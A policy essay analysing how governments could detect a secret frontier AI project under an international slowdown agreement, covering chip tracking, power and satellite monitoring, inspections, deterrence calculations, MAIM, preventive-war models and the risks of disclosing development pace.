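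The pattern of power consumption over time may reveal more than the total. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this as a cycle repeating about once a second, with consumption falling by around 30 percent in each pause. An operator could hide the cycle by smoothing the load with batteries or similar equipment, at some expense. A meter could then detect the same cycle in the power flowing in and out of the batteries.

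This method needs a meter close to the site, so it would be more useful for checking a suspicious building than for finding one. The paper also tested it only on simulated data, because operators don't share measurements of whole facilities. Finding smoothing equipment would prove little, since operators may install it only to protect the grid.

### Why several authors would rather track chips

Searching for data centres works best if a project needs one enormous site, but a project may be able to spread its work across smaller ones. Google trained early versions of Gemini across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could split a training run needing 100,000 H100 chips across 20 sites of 5,000 each. A government determined to cheat could afford this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. Scher and Thiergart think searching might work for sites with more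 than 50,000 AI chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for satellites at about 10,000. The figures differ partly because Scher and Thiergart assume that a capable state is hiding the site.

Splitting up a project also gives the cheat more sites to hide. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that at least one would be discovered would be 64 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be only 18 percent.

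AI chips would be easier to track than data centres because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. They would then not need to search every data centre. Most contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to enter.

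Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of chips throughout their working lives. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. Inspectors who asked to see 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The owner might claim that the missing chip had broken and been thrown away, so the rules would also have to require proof of destruction.

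A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret key to show that the reply is its own, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer reply from the expected place.

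Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that existing chips were probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and that better ones were at least two years away. Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip had stopped replying. Investigators would still have to find the chip.

### Chips that tracking would miss

Chips made in uncooperative factories are the hardest to track. China's SMIC makes advanced chips, and Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs monitoring. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of circuit-printing machines, but only if China let them in.

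American export controls limit how many chips China has, and Anthropic credits them with part of the lead that democracies have in computing power. But the controls also make China's chips harder to count, because a chip that a Chinese company makes at home or buys through smugglers leaves less of a record abroad than one it buys openly from Nvidia.

Customs officials can look for smuggling by comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its known data centres. American officials already check that exported weapons reach the declared buyer under the Blue Lantern programme. Smugglers can split orders between front companies or send chips through a third country. Suppliers of cooling equipment and other specialised parts may also hold useful records, because a site with smuggled chips still needs those parts.

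Chips that already exist may be the hardest to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If those 3.36 million chips were about as fast as H100s, 3 percent of them would be enough for the 20 small sites described above. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

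If an agreement tracked every new chip, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A secret project could not add to its hidden stock, but it could learn to use those chips more efficiently. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 4,000 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. If other states were still advancing, they would probably have more capable models by then, but under a general halt the secret project could take the lead.

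Research can need even less computing power. According to Scher, developers could have found about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find a cluster that small. But many methods that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a project trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips.

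### Money and inspections

Banks can report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. One money-laundering report in the early 2010s led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. But shell companies can hide the buyer, and financial records are less useful against a government that buys chips from its own factories with money from a secret budget, because no foreign bank handles the payment.

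A suspicious payment, image or electricity bill can justify an inspection, but the suspected state must agree to it unless it has already consented by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's agreement, could approve search warrants for AI projects.

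Inspectors can count chips and read records once they are inside a building, but someone has to tell them which building to visit, as in Iraq before 1991. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors visit declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms.

### People who know

The public lists of contributors to frontier models show how many people might know about a large project. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres, any of whom might reveal a secret project.

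Governments could encourage people to report secret AI projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state could still stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings, though these need the state's cooperation.

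If each of 300 people on a secret project has an independent 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 78 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the project needs only 30 people, the chance falls to 14 percent. Both figures may be too high for a closed state. For example, the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted 17 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected.

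Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems to report violations. A project could train its systems not to report them, but the people who did the training would also be potential whistleblowers.

Interviews can catch staff who are trying to hide a project, for example when two colleagues give different accounts of the same month, but they fail if the staff lie well. Scher would fund research into lie detection, while admitting that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. But Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

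An intelligence agency could also look for a secret project by tracking researchers. Estimates of how many people could advance frontier AI vary widely, but Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. The agency could watch their movements, as Britain did with Heisenberg, and look for experts who stop publishing or leave a job without an obvious new employer. But many AI researchers already publish little for commercial reasons, and a project that relied on automated AI research would need fewer famous scientists.

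### Espionage

Espionage can provide evidence of any of these things, and it doesn't require permission. Inspectors often depend on it too. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 protected some of this surveillance by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. Small countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. However, an intelligence agency may be unwilling to share its evidence with other governments if that would expose a source.

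*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report also warns that spies could steal or monitor models in the leading data centres. The public version is redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. If the claim is right, China would have a good chance of noticing these companies moving staff or chips into a secret project. Better security would then make American denials harder for China to check.

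### What has been tested

Few of these methods have been tested on anything like the real task of finding a frontier AI project that a capable state is trying to hide.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Closest real test |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and exhaust | Nobody's | Large data centres that nobody was hiding |
| Power patterns | Someone with access to a meter near the site | None; simulated data only |
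| Chip sales and customs records | Chipmakers and exporting states | Epoch AI traced 78% of chips to an owner |
| Location checks on chips | Chipmakers and chip owners | None known against a state with physical access to the chips |
| Financial records | Banks | Bribery and money-laundering cases |
| Inspections | The suspected state | Nuclear and chemical sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nobody's for whistleblowers; the state's for interviews | Financial fraud, Soviet biological weapons |
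| Espionage | Nobody's | Hidden weapons programmes, with mixed results |

Most of the methods that governments could use immediately are old, and nobody knows how well they would detect a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Combining the methods

Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong when combined. Suppose a government uses three independent methods, which have a 20, 30 and 10 percent chance respectively of finding a given project each year. The project escapes all three in a year with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50 percent, so the government has about a 50 percent chance of finding it within a year. Over three years that chance rises to about 87 percent, compared with 66 percent for the best of the three methods alone.

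Judging by history, this is too optimistic. If the Soviet biological weapons programme had faced a 50 percent chance of discovery every year, it would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of going undiscovered for 17 years. Either the yearly chance of discovery was much lower, or the detection methods tended to fail together.

Detection methods tend to miss the same projects because a state that hides well from one method usually hides well from the others. A security service that vets staff carefully will probably also bury the cables and use cash. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and the three methods together find 89 percent of the careless ones each year but only 10 percent of the careful ones. The government finds about half of all projects in the first year but only 63 percent after three years, because most of those left are careful.

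Links between detection methods can also help the searcher. Baker and colleagues point out that a state hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, whose employees could talk. Spies can likewise use a satellite image to decide which town to visit.

Baker and colleagues also warn that an inspection system is only about as strong as its weakest part. A state could cheat by misusing its declared chips or by building a hidden site, and it will choose whichever is less likely to be detected. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 30 percent of hidden sites, better cameras at the declared sites would make little difference.

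### What false alarms cost

Search methods also produce false alarms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Suppose one of them hides a secret project, and a method flags 90 percent of sites that hide one and 5 percent of sites that don't. It would wrongly flag about 25 sites, so any one alarm would have less than a 4 percent chance of being right. Searching smaller data centres as well would mean checking many more sites, which would produce more false alarms.

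Using more detection methods over a longer period raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly flagging an honest state, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one will do so within three years. The suspected state may have to open a military base or a company's laboratory to clear its name. If it refuses, its rival may speed up its own AI development to compete with a project that does not exist.

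Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* shows how suspicion of a secret AI project can begin. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that a large military complex under construction near Beijing may partly serve to hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He acknowledges that his review was preliminary and that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal any evidence if it had such a programme. This is true, but analysts made the same argument about Iraq, and it could be made about any closed site.

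Combining different kinds of records might help to separate real projects from coincidences. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes doing this with public data on companies, imports, building permits, electricity, water and hiring. An unexplained building would attract more attention if the shell company behind it had also imported cooling equipment and advertised for data-centre engineers. The post describes the idea as very raw. A state that knew which records the system used could also keep its project out of them.

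Governments can also limit the damage by responding in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site in question, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in its work, and only later imposing penalties. This gives an honest state several chances to clear itself, but the delay also gives a guilty state time to move its chips.

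## Whether a secret AI project would be worth the risk

A government considering breaking an AI agreement would have to estimate how much computing power it could hide, how fast its project would advance, how likely other states were to notice, and how they would respond. Deterrence works when the government concludes from these estimates that cheating isn't worth the risk. Researchers have quantified the first two, though most of their figures are informed guesses.

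### How much computing power a state could hide

The fullest attempt to assess whether a secret AI project would be worth the risk accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In the scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly in very large data centres and the rest through chipmakers' customer records.

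The AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader's comment on the group's *Plan A*. This is an 80 percent interval, and it assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments do their work competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The comment gives a median of 1.5 million, which a member of the group said was before accounting for detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has only about 500,000.

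The year's head start matters because a state can hide chips most easily before anyone is counting them. Long negotiations would give a state planning to cheat more time to hide them, unless governments began keeping chip records before they signed an agreement.

A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows the true number. Some would be chips a state had hidden beforehand. Others might be gaming chips it had bought in bulk and modified, although other states would quite likely notice that. Koopmanschap and Barten instead start from the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

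Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. Many chips have therefore escaped American controls, but that does not make them available to a secret project. Many different buyers probably hold them and use them for ordinary business, and smuggling them required deceiving American officials, not inspectors inside China.

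| Source | Hidden H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | 10,000–500,000 | Personal guess |
| AI Futures Project, as quoted in a comment | 200,000–2.8 million (median 1.5 million) | Share of the scenario's 200 million |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Up to about 1 million | Chips with no known owner in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China, not hidden by China |

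The estimates refer to different years, and the world's stock of chips is growing quickly, so a million hidden chips would be a much larger share of the total in 2026 than in 2029.

### How fast a hidden project would advance

Even a secret project at the low end of the estimates could break proposed rules. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the strictest limit in about three days, and 500,000 would reach the loosest in about two months.

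Breaking a limit is much easier than building superintelligence before anyone else. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, the final stretch, when AI systems do most of the research themselves, would go about six times slower. Its 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be 36 times slower, with a range of roughly 12 to 64. The group says that most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, and that its members had different intuitions about secret projects.

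*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The paper found some support for this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose time horizons rose roughly in proportion to the computing power used to train them. If this relationship held even at zero growth, a project that could never add to its hidden chips would eventually stall. This model and the sixfold rule measure different things, but both imply that a shortage of chips slows research a lot.

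The main objection is that algorithmic advances may not need many chips. The MIRI researcher cites early work finding that about two thirds of recent advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that a similar share used fewer than 10²² calculations in their experiments. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in under three weeks. Chip controls alone would therefore have blocked only about a third of the advances.

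A project with 16 chips still might not have found them all, because many researchers tried many ideas, and the ones that failed also used chips. MIRI proposes that inspectors approve the methods used in any run above 10²² calculations, which would stop a cheater from testing new ideas at scale on declared chips.

A hidden project would also need skilled researchers. The MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Automated AI research would reduce this dependence on people.

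A commenter on the AI Futures Project's list raises a more extreme possibility, that a project might discover a much more brain-like design and not need any more chips. By some estimates a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the raw processing of more than a million brains. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds to a similar worry by saying that sudden design improvements that work with far less than frontier computing power have been rare. This is a fair reason to think such an improvement unlikely in a given year, but an agreement meant to last decades would have to allow for one.

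### When cheating pays

Let *d* be the chance that other states discover the project in time to stop it, *s* the chance that it succeeds if they do not, *V* the value of success to the cheat, and *P* the penalty if they discover it. Cheating pays if

(1 − *d*) × *s* × *V* > *d* × *P*.

With a 70 percent chance of discovery and a 30 percent chance of success, the left side is 0.09*V* and the right side is 0.7*P*. The penalty must therefore exceed about 13 percent of the prize to deter the cheat. The required penalty, as a share of the prize, changes quickly with the other two numbers:

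| Chance of discovery | Success 10% | Success 30% | Success 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 70% | 140% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 4% | 13% | 26% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

Better detection is especially useful because it reduces the chance of winning the prize as well as increasing the chance of the penalty.

Even 13 percent of the value of winning could be a large penalty, because leaders may value winning very highly. If a government valued it at ten years of national income, the penalty would have to cost more than 15 months of that income. Sanctions on a large economy are unlikely to do so much damage. The penalty also has to be believable. If the government thinks other states will impose it only half the time, the penalty must be twice as large.

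False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they can lead to the punishment of states that have kept their word. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a state's risk of punishment. In the previous section's example, an honest state had a 37 percent chance of a false alarm within three years. If every alarm led to punishment, cheating would add only 33 percentage points to that risk, and the penalty would have to exceed 27 percent of the prize to deter it.

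The risk of losing control of the system makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that a third of successful projects end in a loss of control, and that this is as bad for the cheat as winning is good. The expected value of success falls to a third of what it was, and a penalty above about 4 percent of the prize would be enough to deter cheating. A leader who dismissed the danger would leave it out of this calculation, and might also be the most likely to start a secret project.

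All of these numbers are the cheat's own estimates, so a secret detection method can catch cheating but cannot deter it. Governments therefore have some reason to show what they can detect, although each demonstration also helps rivals avoid detection.

### Whether the agreement itself helps the cheat

One reply is that a slow secret project could still win, because the agreement has slowed everyone else. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say he aims to replace a breakneck race with about a decade of slower, transparent development. That would also give a secret project about a decade to catch up.

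Whether it could do so depends on the size of the hidden project compared with the leader that would have existed without an agreement. In this illustration, an unrestricted leader with 25 million H100-equivalents would need one year to reach superintelligence, and the agreement stretches that to ten. Applying the AI Futures Project's rule to a hidden project gives these times:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed | Range from the group's interval |
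|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 73 | 20–146 |
| 500,000 | 21 | 8–34 |
| 1.5 million | 9 | 5–13 |
| 2.8 million | 5 | 3–7 |

On these assumptions, the reply is wrong about a project with 100,000 chips, probably wrong about one with 500,000, and right about one with 1.5 million if nobody discovers it. Other assumptions could change these results considerably. An unrestricted leader with 100 million H100-equivalents would be further ahead of any hidden project, while a hidden project that used methods published by open projects would move faster than the table shows. Chips also fail over time. If a tenth failed each year, 500,000 would shrink to about 174,000 after a decade, although the MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate of the true rate.

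Discovery changes the result because the states that kept the agreement still have their chips. In the example, a rival that resumed at full speed would need at most a year to finish, so the secret project with 1.5 million chips would have to stay hidden for about eight years, until it was within a year of finishing. With a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, it would have a 17 percent chance of lasting that long. A very careful project with a 10 percent yearly chance of discovery would have a 43 percent chance. If each project also had a 30 percent chance of success if it stayed hidden that long, deterring the first would take a penalty of about 6 percent of the prize, and deterring the second would take about 23 percent.

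This is an argument for letting declared developers keep many chips while limiting what they do with them, as the AI Futures Project proposes. But the list of research questions also mentions Tom Davidson's criticism that these chips are "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, every party could immediately use them for research, and the race would be faster than the one the agreement had stopped. An agreement that scrapped chips would avoid this, but it would make 100,000 hidden chips far more dangerous.

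### Denial, punishment and enforcement

Deterrence by denial makes an action unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens a severe penalty afterwards. Tracking chips is mainly denial, since it lowers *s*, whereas sanctions raise *P*. A rival's ability to resume its own work is also a form of denial. The rival would want to use it anyway, but states sometimes hesitate to carry out a punishment because it hurts them too.

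Enforcement is less developed than detection in most proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately end their analysis at the discovery of a violation, and leave open what response would be enough to deter one. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, by contrast, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the project, and as a last resort destroy the violator's AI infrastructure.

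The MIRI researcher expects leaders to do this if they believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and calls the result "verification at gunpoint". The argument is coherent, but it depends on that belief being widely shared. A leader who held it would have little reason to cheat. If one government held it and another did not, the second might doubt that the first would bomb a nuclear power's data centres, while the first might feel it had no choice but to do it.

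### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think that states would threaten each other's AI projects even without an agreement. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

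Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that a state close to an overwhelming lead in AI gives its rivals a reason to attack, and they add that the rivals would be in danger even if that state lost control of its system. The rivals might secretly corrupt a training run or physically destroy the data centre. A state that expects this will not try for an overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea partly by arguing that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, so stabilising the threats is better than ignoring them.

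For threats of sabotage to work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, states need red lines that they have clearly communicated and can monitor. They also need the ability and the will to carry out the sabotage. The paper raises the questions of whether a state could sabotage the same rival repeatedly and whether governments would develop the methods in time. Secrecy interferes with the monitoring, because a state can't watch for a project to cross a red line without knowing that the project exists.

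Even known projects are hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the inventors of MAIM acknowledge. For example, counting chips would miss a breakthrough in algorithms.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND response to MAIM. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Another is that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state that finished first could also block the attack meant to deter it. Each side would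 therefore grow more suspicious of the other and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

The AI Futures Project's rule supports the objection about targets. If having a tenth of the chips slows a project sixfold, destroying half of its chips would slow it by a factor of only about 1.7. To slow it sixfold, an attacker would have to destroy 90 percent of them. Corrupting a training run or sabotaging the power supply might require hitting fewer targets, but the owner could repair the damage.

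Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with advantages that take years to become useful, so no single moment would give one state permanent dominance. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual too. If he is right, a hidden project would be worth less to the cheating state, and its rivals would have less reason to attack. His argument is weaker if automated AI research speeds up as sharply as Kokotajlo's group expects.

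Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep pace with China in AI and make society more resilient to AI-related harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends preparing to withstand dangerous developments rather than trying to restrict the pace of AI.

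Protecting AI systems from attack can make it harder to reassure rivals. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system so that nobody could destroy it in one attack. A Chinese analyst would find it hard to tell a data centre hidden for protection from one hidden to cheat. MAIM has a similar problem, since the threat of sabotage gives even an honest state a reason to conceal its work. A promise not to attack declared sites would help, because declaring a site would then make it safer.

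### Attacking without proof

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this danger in *Known Unknowns* (2014), using a model of preventive war. In their model, a state can invest in weapons that will greatly strengthen it, and a rival can attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters it and peace lasts. If the state might be able to invest in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapons before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example.

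They also reach the surprising result that more effective attacks are more likely to hit states that are not building anything. In a simplified version, an attack does 3 units of harm to the government that launches it and prevents 10 units if its rival has a secret project, so attacking is worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of such a project is above 30 percent. If rivals cheated by running secret projects more often than that, the government would always attack and cheating would no longer benefit them. If they cheated less often, it would never attack and cheating would be safe. In equilibrium, rivals cheat 30 percent of the time, and 70 percent of attacks hit honest states. If an attack prevented only 6 units of harm, rivals would cheat half the time, and only half of the attacks would hit honest states.

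In the worked example about belief in a secret project, the government still put the chance of one at 37 percent after its rival published its pace of AI development. A search that found nothing lowered that estimate to 25 percent. If the government would attack at any estimate above 30 percent, publication alone would not have prevented the attack, but the search would have.

Debs and Monteiro studied military investments in general, and AI differs from the weapons they had in mind. An attack on an AI project might be a quiet cyberattack that costs much less than an invasion. Having this milder option could make governments less likely to go to war, but they would also find an attack worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion. If the attack in the example cost 1 instead of 3, a 10 percent suspicion would be enough, and very few governments could lower a rival's suspicion that far.

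### A supervised project for comparison

Under an agreement that halted frontier AI, governments would gradually know less about what a cheat could achieve. After ten years without frontier research, nobody would know whether 100,000 hidden chips were still harmless. The MIRI researcher discusses a proposal for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project. They would give it only as many chips as they thought a secret project might have, and watch how far it got.

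Such a project would replace a guess about *s*, the cheat's chance of success, with something closer to a measurement. If it made little progress, governments could be less suspicious and less ready to attack. If it advanced quickly, they would know to search harder or tighten the limits on chips. Its researchers might also learn which experiments a small project would need to run, so inspectors could look for them.

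The authorities would have to choose how many chips the supervised project uses. The MIRI researcher's estimate of hidden computing power runs from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and under the AI Futures Project's rule, a project at the top of that range would move about 21 times as fast as one at the bottom. Choosing the low figure could leave governments falsely reassured. With the high figure, the supervised project would probably be ahead of any real secret project, which would give governments useful warning but also make the supervised project the first to build whatever they feared.

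The MIRI researcher is undecided about the idea, comparing it both to security testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems, and to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". The researcher adds that governments would probably not need a halt if the authorities could safely supervise work towards superintelligence. Governments could reduce the danger by stopping the supervised project well before it reached the most dangerous capabilities, but they would then learn less about how a cheat might complete the last stage. Even a full comparison could miss a cheat's lucky discovery, because it would show only what one team had managed with those chips, and a secret project with different researchers might do better.

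## Whether disclosure helps a rival leapfrog

A government that no longer fears a rival's secret project may still choose not to slow down. It could see the rival's restraint as a chance to overtake it, using what the rival has published. Anthropic had a similar worry when it redacted METR's evidence. The severity of the danger depends on what a disclosure reveals and how soon the leader would notice a rival catching up.

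### What a disclosure gives away

A developer that publishes information about its progress may show rivals where it stands, that a result is possible, or how to achieve it. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace mainly shows where Anthropic stands. A rival could use it to decide how hard to work, but not to improve a model.

Knowing that something is possible is more useful. Suppose a developer has ten ideas for solving a problem, needs a month to test each, and thinks that probably none of them works. It may never start testing. If it hears that a competitor has solved the problem with one of the ten, it has good reason to test them, and will need 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If it also hears which idea worked, it needs one month.

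OpenAI disclosed the discovery about longer reasoning in September 2024 with a preview of its model o1, but it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, so it is hard to know how much the announcement helped. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so other developers got the method as well as the model.

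Secrecy doesn't always protect a discovery. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered and kept secret for years. Academic researchers later found and published it without any hint that it already existed.

Some figures reveal more than their publisher may intend. Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26 percent of its research shows where the company stands, but rivals can also learn from it that AI systems are good enough for a leading developer to rely on them this much.

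### Overtaking before the leader notices

Economists have studied overtaking in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins the patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a firm that had fallen behind would keep competing. In their simplest model, two firms compete, and research costs too much for both to continue until one succeeds. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

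A firm that starts slightly earlier can always stay ahead in experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower can foresee this and gives up at the start, although it might have won with luck.

The result changes in another version, where the firms move in rounds and see each other's choices only after each round. A firm can do nothing, take one step, or sprint by taking two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. A follower that is one step behind sometimes sprints, because it may draw level before the leader can respond. The leader sometimes sprints too, so that the follower cannot count on catching up.

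For example, suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. The leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is three. According to the paper's formulas, the leader takes a single step two thirds of the time, and the follower sprints, taking two steps, about 15 percent of the time. The follower therefore draws level in about 10 percent of such rounds. As rounds get shorter and each side learns of the other's progress sooner, the follower has to be closer to the leader for a sprint to be worth trying.

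A simpler example shows how much it can matter when a leader learns that a rival has sped up. Suppose a follower is 6 units behind, where one unit is a month of the leader's normal progress. It secretly speeds up and gains half a unit a month, so it would draw level after 12 months. If the leader finds out after 3 months and matches the new pace, it keeps a lead of 4.5 units. If it finds out after 15 months, it is 1.5 units behind.

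Seeing the follower's progress protects the leader in this example. Publishing the leader's own pace would not have helped. If American developers published their figures and Chinese ones did not, China would know how far behind it was, but the United States would not know whether China was gaining.

One-sided disclosure could even prompt a rival to try to overtake the leader. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower one step behind would sprint if it knew that the leader was about to take the slower, less expensive step. A rival would learn this from published figures showing that the leader had slowed down. The follower would have much less to gain from sprinting if the leader could see the sprint as it began.

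A visible American lead is less likely to make China give up than the patent-race model implies. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, so a firm that is far behind may stop spending. A country in second place in AI still gets useful systems, and its government may pay to continue at a loss.

Firms in a race sometimes publish early successes to discourage competitors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives that economists have proposed for such disclosure, including signalling strength and persuading cautious rivals to leave the race. Publishing is risky because it can also give competitors the technology behind the success.

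### Holding to a slower pace

The best theoretical support for disclosing pace comes from a model of mutual restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the model, two firms can advance at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety measures improve at a steady rate below that maximum. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety measures, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" roughly means letting safety keep up.

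The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in an assurance game.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before it deploys a model. A firm that breaks the agreed slower pace can advance at full speed during that time without provoking a response. Its gain is the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is 40 percent of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the firm gains a lead worth 3.6 months of full-speed work. With a delay of one month, the lead is worth 0.6 months.

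Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model cannot copy each other, so disclosure reveals only how far a firm has progressed. The model also does not include an undisclosed third project. An evaluator would have to work inside both competitors.

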